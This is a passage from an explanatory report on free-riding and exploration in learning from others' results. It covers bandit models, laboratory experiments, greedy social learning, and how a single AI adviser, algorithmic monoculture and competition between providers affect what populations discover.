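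The possibility of bluffing affects when players stop exploring, even if nobody bluffs. Suppose players were expected to give up while their belief was still above p̂. If Ana tried again, Ben would take it as a sign that she had succeeded, so she would benefit from trying again. Exploration therefore can't end above p̂ in a pure equilibrium, where nobody chooses at random. Below p̂, a player who hasn't been convinced that the other succeeded never explores, even to mislead.

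These facts put limits on the total. If the lone player would explore at the starting belief, the number of trials of a bad arm in a pure equilibrium is at least the planner's number minus two, and at most twice the planner's number. The upper limit is so high because each player may repeat work that the other has already done without success. With more players, it is the planner's number multiplied by the number of players. (Renault and colleagues consider only equilibria with reasonable beliefs, in which nobody mistakes a switch to the safe arm for a sign of success.)

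For some starting beliefs, however, very patient players have no pure equilibrium unless a good arm yields a reward on nearly every try. Without one, they must choose at random in some situations and may explore too little. Renault and colleagues describe a case in which the planner would make two trials and the players make one, two or three.

More exploration also doesn't necessarily make people better off. Hiding failures means hiding successes too, so people learn about successes more slowly. In the 48% example, Ana and Ben together do about 10% worse in the private equilibrium, by the planner's measure, than if Ana made a single trial and Ben saw the result. Hiding results would therefore be a doubtful remedy for free-riding. It also wouldn't help users who can't see one another's choices, because Ben's inferences all come from watching what Ana chooses.

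### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can show whether people respond to these incentives. In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) used a game long enough to allow free-riding but too short to allow encouragement. Fifty-two students played 20 rounds in changing pairs. Each round had two periods, and in each period a player could take a fixed sum or draw three balls from an urn with an unknown share of red ones, earning $5 for each red ball. Both players saw the first period's results before choosing again. Second-period results could not affect later choices, because the next round used a different urn.

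The fixed sum was $4, $8 or $12, and each player knew the partner's. If all shares of red balls are equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average. A player with $4 should therefore draw whatever the partner does, and a player with $12 should not draw. A player with $8 gives up 50 cents on average by drawing, but the information from three draws is worth $1.25 to this player in the second period, so the player should draw if the partner won't. If the partner is drawing, three more draws add only about 14 cents of information, so the player should free-ride.

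| Player's fixed sum | Partner's fixed sum | Predicted first choice | Share who drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Draw | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | Don't draw | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | Draw | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | Don't draw | 2% |

Players with $8 drew about twice as often when they could not expect their partner to draw. This is evidence of strategic free-riding, since players who ignored their partner would have drawn equally often in both cases. But when drawing was in their own interest, they chose not to more than half of the time. Boyce and colleagues conclude that players valued information, but too little. Failing to draw cost only about 75 cents and drawing unnecessarily about 36 cents, which may be why these mistakes were so common.

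Hoelzemann and Klein point out another possible reason. Nobody told the players how likely the different urns were, so a player who expected few red balls would have been right to draw less. *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), the published version of the study, attributes the lack of exploration to decision errors and somewhat pessimistic starting beliefs, not to a dislike of risk.

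Hoelzemann and Klein's own experiment with the exponential bandit gave players a known starting belief and much more time. It also tested the kind of cooperation that Hörner and colleagues describe. In the best equilibrium of this game, players explore together down to the lone player's cut-off and then stop for good. The theory predicts that they should follow simple cut-off rules as often as people in the control groups, who could learn nothing from one another, but the results were very different.

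| Behaviour | Pairs, common arm | Pairs, control | Threes, common arm | Threes, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration just above the lone player's cut-off | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Players who followed a cut-off rule | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one person exploring | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms per player | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Hoelzemann and Klein find it puzzling that players avoided an equilibrium that is better and simpler, and they suspect that players liked taking turns. The players also had little money at stake in this choice. In pairs, the best equilibrium is worth 1,699 points on average and the Markov equilibria about 1,690, while a player who learned nothing from a partner could expect 1,621. Using the partner's results mattered much more than coordinating perfectly. Eye-tracking showed that people with a common arm spent more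 time looking at their partners' results. They also earned more than the control groups, but the difference was statistically significant by the usual standard only in groups of three.

People sometimes held back from exploring when they had no strategic reason to. At beliefs so high that exploring was best whatever the others did, pairs with a common arm explored 68% of the time, compared with 90% for control pairs. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that people may have meant to free-ride later and misjudged when to start. In pairs, the gap between the common-arm and control groups was significantly wider at beliefs where free-riding is worthwhile. In groups of three it was not, so the evidence that people held back for strategic reasons is stronger for pairs.

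People also explored for longer than they should have. Below the lone player's cut-off, where nobody should explore, pairs with a common arm still explored 51% of the time in the longest game, and control pairs explored 66% of the time. Since the rate was lower with a common arm, there was no sign of an encouragement effect, and there should be none when breakthroughs are conclusive. Hoelzemann and Klein recommend testing for the effect in games with inconclusive news, and studying games with private results.

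Free-riding was much weaker in an experiment reported in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025). One partner's breakthrough paid both members of a two-person team, so each could free-ride on the other's success as well as on the information. In theory, people who can see each other's effort should try less hard at first, because a visible effort that fails makes the partner more pessimistic and less willing to continue. Participants did become more pessimistic after seeing efforts fail, and they expected the same of their partners, but they tried harder when their effort was visible. Brütt's preferred explanation is that people were leading by example and setting a norm of high effort. Such a norm depends on people seeing what their partners do, and participants in this experiment also had a direct share in their partners' success.

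## When each user makes only a few choices

Far-sighted players who face the same problem for years have some reason of their own to explore. Most people with a sore knee don't, because they look up what worked for others, pick a routine and never face the choice again. Such short-lived users make one or a few choices and ignore the value of the results to later users.

Suppose such users arrive one after another, each sees every earlier result, and each picks the option with the best record. Together they behave like the greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far. This is pure exploitation, because users learn from earlier results but nobody makes a choice in order to gain information. Anything mathematicians prove about the algorithm therefore also holds for the population.

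### How one bad result can settle the matter

Suppose strengthening helps 70% of the runners who try it and stretching helps 50%, but nobody knows these rates. So far, one runner has tried each routine. The chance that strengthening failed and stretching succeeded is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

If this happens, the next runner sees that strengthening failed in its only trial and stretching succeeded in its only trial, so they choose stretching. Stretching's average will drift down towards 50% but never reach zero, because the record includes that first success. Strengthening's average stays at zero because nobody tries it again. In 15% of such populations, a single unlucky trial leads all later runners to avoid the better routine. Among 10,000 later runners, about 2,000 more would have recovered with strengthening.

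The total chance of failure is above 15% because people can get stuck in other ways. For example, if both routines succeed at first and strengthening then fails twice, its record of one success in three may be poor enough that people never try it again.

### How common these failures are

Real options have usually been tried more than once. If ten runners have tried each routine, the chance that strengthening failed all ten is only about 6 in a million. But Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, show that much milder bad luck is enough to stop everyone from trying the better option again. This happens if the better option's average over its first N trials is somewhat too low and the worse option's average stays above that level from then on.

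For users who simply compare averages, they prove that the chance of this is at least of the order of

(1/√N) · e^(−C·N·Δ²),

where Δ is the difference between the two success rates and C is a constant that they leave unspecified. While N is well below 1/Δ², the second factor hardly matters, and four times as many initial trials only halve the guaranteed chance of failure. Once N is far above 1/Δ², the initial trials nearly always show which option is better. For rates of 70% and 50%, 1/Δ² is 25 trials. For rates of 51% and 50%, it is 10,000. Failures are therefore hardest to rule out between options that are nearly equal, where each person also loses least by choosing wrongly.

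Some users don't judge options by their plain averages. Banihashem and colleagues let each user rate an option anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of trials and η measures how far users stray from the data. This covers optimists, who rate every option at the top of its range, and pessimists, who rate every option at the bottom. It also covers users who choose partly at random or give more weight to recent results. For any fixed η, the chance of failure has a positive lower bound however many users arrive, though this bound falls exponentially as η rises.

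For example, if strengthening has failed its only trial, an optimist with η = 1 rates it at 0 + √(1/1), or 100%, and is willing to try it again. After four straight failures the rating is 50%, and after five it is 45%, which is below stretching's long-run success rate. A routine that works 70% of the time has a 0.24% chance of failing five times in a row, but a 30% chance of failing a single trial, which can be enough to put off other users. Doubling η roughly doubles the number of failures needed to put off the optimist.

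A few optimists can protect everybody else by trying the better option often enough for its record to recover, after which the other users choose it too. If optimists are rarer, the recovery takes longer, but the extra loss doesn't grow with the number of users. Pessimists of any degree are about as prone to failure as people who go by averages. Even optimists eventually fail some of the time unless their optimism grows roughly with the logarithm of the population size.

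Perfectly rational users can also fail. Suppose everyone starts with correct beliefs about how likely different success rates are and updates them by Bayes' rule. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the true success rates of the two options, with option 1 looking better at the start. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the chance that nobody ever tries option 2 is at least E[μ₁ − μ₂], the difference in success rates that users expect at the start.

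To prove this, let Z be the expected value of μ₁ − μ₂ given the results so far. New results can move Z up or down, but the average change is zero, since rational people can't predict which way they will change their minds. So Z still averages E[μ₁ − μ₂] when someone first chooses option 2, or at the end if nobody does. Z is zero or less if someone has switched, and at most 1 if nobody has, so the chance that nobody switches must be at least E[μ₁ − μ₂].

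This guarantee is often far below the actual probability. In the earlier example, where option 1 was worth 4 to 8 points and option 2 was worth 0 to 10, it is only 10% once the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but the population never tried option 2 in 75% of cases. That is harmless when option 2 is worse. But if option 1's results give no information about option 2, people will sometimes ignore option 2 when it is better, and the total loss then grows in proportion to the number of users.

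### Letting each user try several times

People often get more than one attempt, which gives them a reason to explore for their own benefit. Someone using an AI system to write a CV may try several prompts and keep the best result. Even if each user explores only a little, the total over thousands of users could be large. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) ask whether this exploration prevents learning failures. One of their motivating cases is people sharing their experiences of prompting an AI system.

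In this model, each user makes m choices in a row between two options with unknown success rates. All users start with the same beliefs, see the full record of earlier choices and results, and plan their own m choices as well as possible. They may value their results differently. For a CV, only the best attempt counts. A programmer who uses an AI system to write many pieces of code cares about the total, and an employer who has to treat every job application fairly may care about the worst result.

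Each attempt has a selection cost, which represents the time and effort of making it, and users can avoid this cost by skipping the attempt. Suppose the first prompt produces an excellent CV, so further attempts can't improve the score. If users had to make those attempts anyway, they would have no reason to prefer either option and might pick at random. Over many users, these random choices would test both options thoroughly, and the population would learn which is better. With even a tiny selection cost, users stop as soon as they have what they need. The model therefore leaves out people who keep trying prompts out of curiosity, and they could supply a good deal of exploration.

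Banihashem and colleagues find that learning failures remain possible for every fixed number m of choices per user. Their main theorem assumes that selection costs are small and that the order of a user's results doesn't affect the score. Under these assumptions, there is a positive chance that the option that looked worse at the start is better but gets only a limited number of trials, however many users arrive. With two choices per user, failures can also happen when the order matters, even if the first choice is a practice run that doesn't count.

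This is surprising, since a practice run lets users explore while giving up almost nothing. But exploring is useful to a user only if the result could change what that user does next. Suppose that users have five choices each and at first consider every success rate for strengthening equally likely. After five failures and no successes, they estimate its rate at 1 in 7. At best, the next user would see four successes in a row and have one choice left to use that information. Even then, the estimate would rise only to 5 in 11, or 45%. If the estimate for stretching stays above that, the user has nothing to gain from trying strengthening, and neither does anyone who comes later.

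The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other numbers of choices, again assuming that strengthening works 70% of the time and stretching 50%. Losses are measured in successes per user and ignore selection costs.

| Choices per user | Early failures that can end exploration | Chance of these failures | Loss if only the best attempt counts | Loss if every attempt counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
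| 1 | 1 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7% | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.24% | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the average regret of T users is at least c₀(T − N₀), where c₀ and N₀ are positive numbers that don't depend on T. Regret therefore grows linearly with the number of users, as in the earlier two-option example.

Linear regret can still be small, because c₀ may be tiny. The theorem's lower bound on the chance of failure falls exponentially with m, and nobody knows how fast the actual chance falls. In the table, users who keep the best of five attempts rarely get stuck this way and lose little when they do. The theorem shows that failures don't disappear altogether for people who try a few prompts and keep the best, but it doesn't show whether they are common enough to matter.

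The theorem also covers only two options, although Banihashem and colleagues extend it to cases where two options look much better than all the others at the start. A more serious limit for AI users is that the theorem assumes everyone sees how often people tried each option and how well it did on average. Review sites come close to this, but chatbot users have no such record, and most outcomes never reach the provider. Researchers don't yet know what happens when people see only part of the history, even when each person makes only one choice. In the game where Ana and Ben saw only each other's choices, hiding results sometimes prolonged exploration. A platform that controls what users see can also sometimes get them to explore through its recommendations.

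### When exploitation alone is enough

Sometimes a population finds the best option even though nobody sets out to explore. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) show that, for problems with a finite number of possibilities, this happens exactly when people who knew only the true success rate of a worse option could tell that it was worse.

Suppose the runners know that one routine works 70% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. If they all stretch, they will eventually notice that stretching works only half the time and conclude that strengthening is better. But if strengthening could have any success rate, their results would be equally consistent with it working 30% of the time, in which case stretching would be the right choice. Slivkins and colleagues call such a possibility a decoy. They prove that exploitation alone can stay stuck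 on the worse option forever if there is a decoy, and that otherwise its regret grows only logarithmically with time.

This kind of helpful structure requires more than knowing that similar options have similar payoffs, or that payoffs follow a straight line or a smooth curve. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every problem of these types when all users are alike. They also show that where exploitation alone does succeed, any algorithm that avoids options it has already identified as worse would succeed too, so the success is due to the structure of the problem.

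Differences between users can also replace deliberate exploration. A runner whose doctor has advised against stretching will do strengthening exercises for personal reasons, and everyone else can learn from the result. Runners with different needs make different choices, so together they try more things than they would if they were all alike.

Small differences can be enough if people know how one person's result applies to another. Suppose that each minute of strengthening adds a fixed benefit and each minute of stretching adds another, but both amounts are unknown. If everyone does 10 minutes of strengthening and 20 of stretching and gains 5 points on average, nobody can tell which part helps more. Strengthening might be worth 0.2 points a minute and stretching 0.15, or strengthening 0.1 and stretching 0.2. Now suppose that some runners happen to do 12 minutes of strengthening because their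 gym class runs longer, and that they gain 5.4 points. The 2 extra minutes added 0.4 points, so strengthening is worth 0.2 a minute and stretching 0.15. Thirty minutes of strengthening alone would then bring 6 points, more than either routine brought.

Slivkins and colleagues prove a general version of this for payoffs that are linear in a set of known features, as in the example. If each option's features vary in enough directions from user to user, any fixed way of choosing eventually produces enough data to estimate all the unknown amounts, although noise makes small differences harder to detect. They also summarize earlier work by Kannan, Bastani, Raghavan and others, in which the regret of exploitation alone is at most about √T/σ. Here σ measures how much these features vary at random, so doubling it halves the limit.

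Variety alone isn't enough. If every runner in the example spent exactly twice as long on stretching as on strengthening, no one could tell from their results which of the two helps more, even if their total times differed widely. The linear rule also matters. Slivkins and colleagues find that failures are again typical when people can assume only that similar users get similar results from similar options. In that case, a 25-year-old sprinter's result may be of little use in predicting a 60-year-old jogger's, however many different people use the forum.

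Having many options that are close to the best also helps. An unlucky start may put people off the best option, but it is unlikely to put them off all the good ones, so they will probably settle on one that is nearly as good. Bayati, Jedor and their colleagues, cited by Slivkins and colleagues, show that regret grows more slowly than the number of users when success rates are spread evenly and there are many more options than the square root of the number of users (100 for 10,000 users).

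Evidence from practice is mixed, as these exceptions would suggest. Slivkins and colleagues cite large-scale experiments by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which exploration was clearly needed in some settings, while the greedy algorithm did well in others.

### How little a free-rider loses

If even one person keeps exploring, others can do very well by watching. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares a free-rider with someone who learns only from their own results, when both make a choice in every round. The regret of the person learning alone must in general grow at least as fast as the logarithm of time, while the free-rider's can stay below a fixed limit forever.

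The free-rider can achieve this by using the explorer's results. The free-rider divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and at the start of each block picks the option that has done best for the explorer. If the explorer has tried some option too rarely, the free-rider adds the missing trials. The chance of picking wrongly shrinks faster than the blocks grow, so the total expected loss is finite.

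Free-riding works if, with high probability, the explorer has tried every option at least γ ln t times by round t. Here γ must be greater than 2 ln 2/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best. If the gap is 0.2, the explorer needs about 240 trials of each option by round 1,000. If the explorer settles on a favourite too early, the free-rider has to do some of the exploring.

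A free-rider may not need to see the explorer's results. Jung and colleagues show that copying the option the explorer has used most can be enough. This requires an explorer who is reliably good as well as good on average. The chance that the explorer's actual losses reach any given fraction of T must fall faster than 1/T. An explorer who very occasionally gives up and uses a bad option for a long stretch can have low average regret and still mislead a copier. A standard algorithm called UCB meets the condition with suitable settings. It behaves like the optimists described above, except that its optimism increases slowly over time, so it never abandons an option permanently.

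Free-riding is harder when people have different needs, because the best option for the explorer may be wrong for the free-rider. Jung and colleagues find that, in a linear model, a free-rider can still keep regret constant if their own needs are a suitable combination of other people's and those people try every option often enough. But the free-rider must also know what the others need and what results they got. If either is missing, in some cases the free-rider's regret grows at least logarithmically, as it would for someone learning alone. For example, if a stranger's tastes might be the same as yours or exactly the opposite, you can't learn whether you would enjoy a restaurant from seeing that the stranger did.

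## What changes when one assistant advises everyone

So far, the runners have read a forum and decided for themselves. Suppose they all instead ask one assistant, which has every reported result and tells each of them which routine to follow. Whether they explore more or less than before depends on what the assistant maximizes. The models of Keller and colleagues and of Banihashem and colleagues don't include an adviser, so the predictions that follow are inferences from them.

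### What the assistant maximizes

If an assistant recommends whatever is best right now for the user who is asking, the population will learn exactly as short-lived users do and be prone to the same learning failures. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) treats this as the right model for an agent sent to find the best Mexican restaurant or mid-sized SUV. Few people want to buy a car that is probably worse so that later customers can learn from it.

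An assistant could also serve each user's long-run interest separately, taking its advice to everyone else as given. Its 100 users would then be like 100 far-sighted players. Each does better if the other 99 explore, so free-riding would return, with the assistant doing it on each user's behalf.

An assistant that maximizes the total payoff of all users can act as the planner if they follow its recommendations. The table compares the three objectives in the exponential bandit, with the same payoffs as before and 100 users who are initially 60% confident that the risky arm is good.

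| The assistant maximizes | Cut-off belief | Chance of missing a good option |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's payoff now | 1/2 | 67% |
| Each user's long-run payoff, separately | 1/3 | 33% |
| The total payoff of all 100 users | 1/102 | 0.7% |

The outcome depends heavily on whether the provider chooses advice separately for each user. If it must choose one rule for all its users, who are alike and will have the same problem for a long time, each of them is better off when everyone follows the planner's scheme than when everyone free-rides. With 100 users and a starting belief of one half, the average payoff was 1.473 under the planner's scheme and 1.153 under free-riding. A provider that cared only about each user's own long-run payoff could therefore still arrive at the planner's scheme. This doesn't work for runners who have the problem for a single week, because the first one loses a point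 and the others get the gain.

The planner's scheme also requires users to follow advice that is bad for them in the short run, though perhaps not many users. Since it doesn't matter who explores, 10 of the 100 users can bring the belief down from 60% to 1/102 if they explore when the assistant asks them to. Each would spend about half as long on the risky arm as the average time one user would wait for a breakthrough from a good arm. A lone user exploring only for their own benefit would continue for more than twice as long as each of the ten. However, the ten would bear all the short-run losses for the other 90, and the assistant would have to receive their results.

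### What pooling does to exploration

Before they had an assistant, the 100 users might have belonged to ten separate forums with ten members each. An assistant that pools their results spreads each discovery to ten times as many people, but it also lets each user wait for 99 others to explore instead of nine.

If far-sighted users decide for themselves, starting from a belief of one half, each separate forum explores as much in total as a lone user would and misses a good option half the time. All ten forums miss it only once in 1,024 cases, so at least one is almost certain to find it. After the merger, the 100 users together explore only as much as a single forum did, so the whole population misses the option half the time. The average user hardly notices, because their chance of ending up with the good option is still one half and the average payoff stays at about 1.153.

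The assistant could let the forums explore separately and combine their records later. Everyone would then almost certainly hear about a good option. But far-sighted users who knew this would have a reason to wait for the combined records instead of exploring, and if they did, there would be less to combine.

Pooling also makes private results public. When Ana and Ben could see each other's choices but not each other's results, they sometimes ran two trials where they would have run only one if the results had been public. An assistant that reported every failure would remove this extra exploration. But it would also report every success immediately, so the users might still be better off.

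Short-lived users ignore the future, so they don't wait for one another to explore. Pooling their results can still make a learning failure more likely. Hedden and Raghavan show this by comparing one assistant that pools all results with several that each see only their own users' results. In this comparison, users choose by comparing averages, and all the assistants start with the same few results.

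Suppose the success rates are again 70% for strengthening and 50% for stretching, and the first trial of each has failed. While the averages are equal, runners toss a coin. After the first success, they always choose the routine that succeeded, because the other's average stays at zero. The chance that stretching succeeds first is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or about 42%. With one assistant, this is the chance that nobody ever learns that strengthening is better. With five separate assistants, nobody learns this only if all five settle on stretching, which has a 1.3% chance. Otherwise, anyone who compared the five records would eventually see which routine is better.

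More generally, let w be the chance, given the starting results, that a population with one assistant settles permanently on the worse option. The chance that k separate groups all do so is w^k, which is less than w unless w is 0 or 1. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, with enough users, the better option is more likely to go unidentified with one assistant than with several. In their simulations with 1,000 users, failures became rarer as the number of assistants rose.

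Separate assistants protect only against bad luck that comes after they separate. If they all begin with the unlucky start described earlier, in which only stretching succeeded in its first trial, then w is 1 and every assistant recommends stretching forever, however many there are. Assistants trained on the same web pages might well share such a misleading start.

The theorem also concerns what an observer could learn from all the records together, not how well users do. Each of the five assistants still has a 42% chance of settling on stretching, so the average runner is no better off than with a single assistant. Runners benefit only if somebody compares the records and passes on the answer.

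Hedden and Raghavan ran another simulation in which employers choose among 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Two employers can't hire the same person in the same round, so some of them have to try candidates further down their lists. All employers see how every hire turns out. They still made better hires and identified the best candidates more reliably when they started with different evidence than when they all started with the same evidence.

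However, the employers with different evidence also had more evidence in total. When Hedden and Raghavan gave every employer all of it, the hires were much better still, and the results identified the best candidates about as well. So a single assistant can do better than many separate advisers if it takes in everything they know. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical, since it would require collecting every hiring manager's opinion, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

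### What common advice does

An assistant that learns nothing from its users can still reduce exploration by giving them all the same advice. Suppose ten physiotherapists each have a 30% chance of wrongly ruling out strengthening exercises. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten rule them out is about 6 in a million. Some patients will almost certainly do the exercises, and other people can see the results.

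Now suppose all ten physiotherapists rely on one assistant, which is wrong only 10% of the time. The average patient gets better advice than before. But there is a 10% chance that no patient tries strengthening, and then nobody will see evidence of the mistake. A more accurate adviser can therefore help today's patients while making errors harder to discover.

This example exaggerates the difference, because real advisers don't make independent mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and that algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The more alike advisers already are, the less variety is lost when one assistant replaces them. For the same reason, five competing assistants may offer much less variety than five independent advisers would.

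People may choose a common adviser even when this makes them worse off as a group. In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, two employers can each use their own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Each may prefer the algorithm whatever the other does, even though their hires would be better on average if neither used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, examines how large this loss can be and concludes that monoculture "is not that bad". According to Hedden and Raghavan, a generalization of the result shows that employers who choose freely always achieve at least half of the best possible total. This is reassuring about the quality of today's hires, but it leaves out what later employers could have learned from a more varied set.

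### A simulation of AI advice in science

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities of 100 researchers, some with an AI assistant and some without. Each researcher makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to tackle a problem. In the example of developing a drug, these include which prediction method to use and which animals to test the drug on. The value of each decision depends on an average of either five or nine others. This makes it easy to get stuck with a combination that no single change improves, even though a very different combination would be better. Modellers call this an NK landscape, where N is the number of decisions and K is the number of others that affect each one.

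In each round, researchers have a 10% or 20% chance of looking at their contacts' work and copying the most successful approach. Otherwise, they either ask the assistant or change one decision themselves, chosen at random from the 5, 10 or 15 they have the expertise to explore. The rate of AI use, the share of these remaining rounds in which they ask the assistant, ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%. Researchers keep a change only if it improves their results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

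The basic assistant can advise on the ten decisions, out of 20, that represent the computational part of the work. It recommends the same choices to everyone, copied from whichever researcher is currently doing best. On average, this reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% compared with communities without AI. Diversity here is the number of decisions on which two researchers differ, averaged over all pairs and added up over time.

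Whether this loss did harm depended on how closely the two halves of the problem were connected. When at least 80% of the dependencies were within the same half, low to moderate AI use led to better final results than no AI. When that share was 70% or less, AI use made little difference at best, and heavy use made the final results worse.

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two reasons. First, advice that helps at first can lead everyone to the same mediocre solution before anybody has found a better one. Second, when the halves are closely connected, computational methods that suit the leading researcher may not suit others, who waste a round finding this out instead of exploring. The early gains lasted, though they were small, in communities where each researcher could explore only five decisions alone. Where researchers could explore 15, early gains often turned into losses, because these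 communities would have found good solutions without help.

The simulation also tests two other kinds of assistant. One copies a randomly chosen member of the top 10% of researchers instead of always copying the best. This kept the benefits even at high rates of use when the two halves were completely independent, but it didn't help with closely connected problems. The other recommends the single computational change that would most improve each researcher's work. This personalized assistant improved results across a much wider range of problems, and at low rates of use it left diversity about as high as without AI, or slightly higher.

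The personalized assistant has an unrealistic advantage, because it is given the exact effect of every change for every researcher. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes recommends a random change, and it did only slightly worse. In another version, the assistant still copies other researchers' computational decisions, but picks the set that best suits the person asking. It did much better than the basic assistant, so fitting advice to the user's situation seems to matter in its own right. But this version is also given each set's performance in advance.

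None of these runs compares one assistant with several independent ones. An earlier study, *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025), comes a little closer by simulating communities in which all, half or none of the researchers had a personalized assistant. In one version, researchers sometimes consulted the assistant instead of copying their contacts. The community where everyone had an assistant did best when researchers consulted it 25% of the time, but the community where only half had one did best at 75%.

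Nobody free-rides in either simulation, since the simulated researchers follow fixed probabilities and don't respond to what others are likely to discover. The losses come entirely from shared advice and the rounds it takes up. The simulated researchers also see immediately and without error whether a change has helped. Real researchers may follow bad advice for years before they notice, so shared advice could do more damage in practice than in these simulations.

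### Whether a provider can afford to explore

An assistant that explores for the sake of all its users has to give some of them advice that is worse for them, and those users may go to a competitor. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) studies two firms that compete only on quality of service. Each firm commits to a learning method in advance and sees only its own users' results. Users know both methods and how many people came before them, but not how those people fared. They choose the firm with the higher expected payoff.

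Suppose two assistants compete for runners. Stretching gives every runner 5 points, while strengthening is equally likely to give them all 8 points or nothing. The greedy assistant recommends stretching. The exploring assistant will have its first user try strengthening, for an average of 4 points, and will then recommend whichever routine is better, for an average of 6.5. The first runner prefers 5 points to 4 and goes to the greedy assistant. Each later runner faces the same choice, so the exploring assistant never gets a first user, and everyone receives 5 points when all but the first could have averaged 6.5.

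Aridor and colleagues prove that this holds generally when all users go to the firm that looks better. The greedy method does at least as well as any other, whatever method the competitor uses, and both firms use it in the only equilibrium. As soon as a firm departs from it, the next user expects a worse result from that firm and goes to its competitor. The firm then gets no new data, so it can't improve.

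A few careless users are enough to change this. Suppose one runner in ten picks an assistant by tossing a coin, so each runner has a 5% chance of ending up with the exploring assistant this way. After ten runners, there is a 40% chance that the exploring assistant has had its trial, which raises the payoff it offers to just over 5 points. From the eleventh runner on, everyone who compares the two assistants chooses the one that explores.

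Competition can still discourage exploration. Aridor and colleagues show that a firm can copy an exploring competitor's method, use the greedy choice for a small share of its users, and win over everyone who compares the two. The copying firm learns more slowly but looks slightly better to each new user. Better methods do well under weaker conditions if users respond gradually to differences in quality, so that a firm that looks slightly worse loses only some of its users. But if users ignored quality, a firm that wanted only to have many users would gain nothing by learning. Moderate competition is therefore best for exploration in this model.

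A single provider that cared about its users' welfare could do better still. Aridor and colleagues note that such a monopolist would choose the best learning method and learn faster, because it would have everybody's data. In their simulations, the first firm to enter the market had more reason to explore than a later entrant, since it could learn and build a reputation before users had an alternative.

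These users each appear only once, but *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) models a single user who returns repeatedly and can switch between two content platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok. Each platform tries to learn what the user likes. Recommending niche content reveals more about the user's tastes than recommending something popular, but the user is less likely to enjoy it. Competing platforms explore less than a monopolist would, though they still explore if the user is patient. The user's patience determines how much the platforms explore, however patient the platforms are, because an impatient user will leave before exploration improves the recommendations.

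The platforms may also end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and both are worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each platform earns 10 with a short-sighted algorithm and that upgrading to a forward-looking one costs 3. If only one platform upgrades, it takes 5 from its competitor, so it ends up with 12 and the competitor with 5. If both upgrade, neither takes anything from the other, and each earns 1 more from a happier user, so each ends up with 8. Upgrading is better for each platform whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither upgraded. Cao and colleagues find such a dilemma when the cost of upgrading is intermediate.

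The dilemma reduces profits but helps users, who always benefit from forward-looking algorithms when platforms compete. Under a monopoly, these algorithms can hurt users by recommending too much niche content. But the exploration in this model teaches a platform about one person's tastes, and that person benefits later. A trial of a knee exercise mostly benefits other people, so even a very patient user might leave rather than take part.

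*Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022), by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, examines two competing platforms and finds that competition can fail to give users the best result even when the platforms share data, which lets users switch without losing the benefit of other users' results. When the data is separate, a user who switches alone loses that benefit, so users may all stay on a platform whose method is not the best.

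When platforms share data, users can free-ride. If one platform follows the planner's scheme and another has the same results, a user can move to the second platform, take the safe arm and still hear of any breakthrough. The first platform would lose its users even though its method is best for everyone. Requiring AI companies to share what they learn could therefore spread discoveries faster but make it harder for any one company to explore.

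In practice, competition hasn't stopped online platforms from exploring. Hedden and Raghavan note that Google sometimes shows search results it rates lower so that it can learn from them, and that Netflix, LinkedIn and most other large platforms run similar experiments. But a poor search result wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, and the platform sees at once whether anyone clicked. Poor advice about a knee or a career does much more harm, and the provider may never hear how it turned out. On the other hand, most people who ask a chatbot for advice can't tell whether another one would have given them better advice. Many of them are careless users in the sense of Aridor and colleagues' model, which gives providers some room to explore.

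Competition can also leave each provider knowing little about people who prefer its rivals. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) describe an "overspecialization trap" in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*. A platform improves its service for its existing users, becomes less attractive to everyone else, and so gets even less data about them. They prove that platforms using existing algorithms can end up serving the population as a whole arbitrarily badly, even when some model would serve it well.

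One proposed remedy is for platforms to query one another's models and learn from the answers. This works if the queried models are good enough, for example if one is a known market leader. But if every assistant learned from the same leader, they would probably share its mistakes too, and users would lose some of the variety that makes several assistants better than one at finding out what works.

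## When asking the assistant replaces finding out

So far, this report has mainly considered the worse week that someone may have when they try something new. Finding out also takes effort, and when an assistant saves people that effort, others can miss out on what those people would have discovered.

### Knowledge as a by-product of effort

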